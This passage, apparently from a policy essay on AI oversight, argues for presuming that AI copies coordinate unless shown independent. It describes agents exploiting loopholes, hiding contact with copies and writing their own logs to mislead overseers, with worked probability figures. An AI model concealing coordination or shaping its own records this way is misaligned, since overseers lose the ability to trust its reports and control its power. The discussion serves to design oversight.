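A badly designed penalty might even weaken the norm. If training rewards an agent for staying just outside an attribution rule, the agent may learn to read its written norms equally narrowly. Liu and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this. Their model trained on the real regulations was better at finding loopholes in the fictional settings than one trained on those settings directly, so loophole-seeking can carry over to rules the model has never seen.

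### Who has to prove independence

A rebuttable presumption gives an agent less reason to hide its links. If the designer presumes that copies should be counted together, an agent gains nothing by leaving no record of contact with its copies. The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the party that has the most information about the relationship. These are strong reasons to use presumptions if agents can find gaps in the tests faster than designers can close them.

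A successful rebuttal lowers the total power attributed to the agent, so wrongly accepting one favours the agent. In court, the other side can challenge a document and a witness who lies risks prison, but an overseer may be reading records that the agent itself wrote.

Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that a copy is independent, and an independent copy produces a clean record 95% of the time. If a copy that is coordinating with the agent can also produce one 90% of the time, because it writes its own log, a clean record raises the probability of independence to only

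$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%$$

If a separate system keeps the log and a coordinating copy gets a clean record only 10% of the time, the probability rises to about 90%. The overseer should therefore give very little weight to the agent's own account of its independence and rely on evidence that the agent can't write or select, such as access records from outside systems and tests that the overseer designs.

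The fact that triggers the presumption also has to be hard to change, or an agent could avoid the presumption without rebutting it. Descent from the same original model is a better trigger than identical files, because even routine retraining changes the files.

Strict evidence rules will also count some agents that are independent. Suppose 800 of 1,000 copies work separately, but the overseer has time to test only 100 chosen at random. About 80 of those will be independent, and 95% of them, or 76, will prove it. The other 724 independent copies will still count towards the agent's total, and the agent may become too cautious to be useful. Its developer will then be tempted to accept weaker evidence, so someone outside the team that trains the agent should decide which rebuttals succeed.
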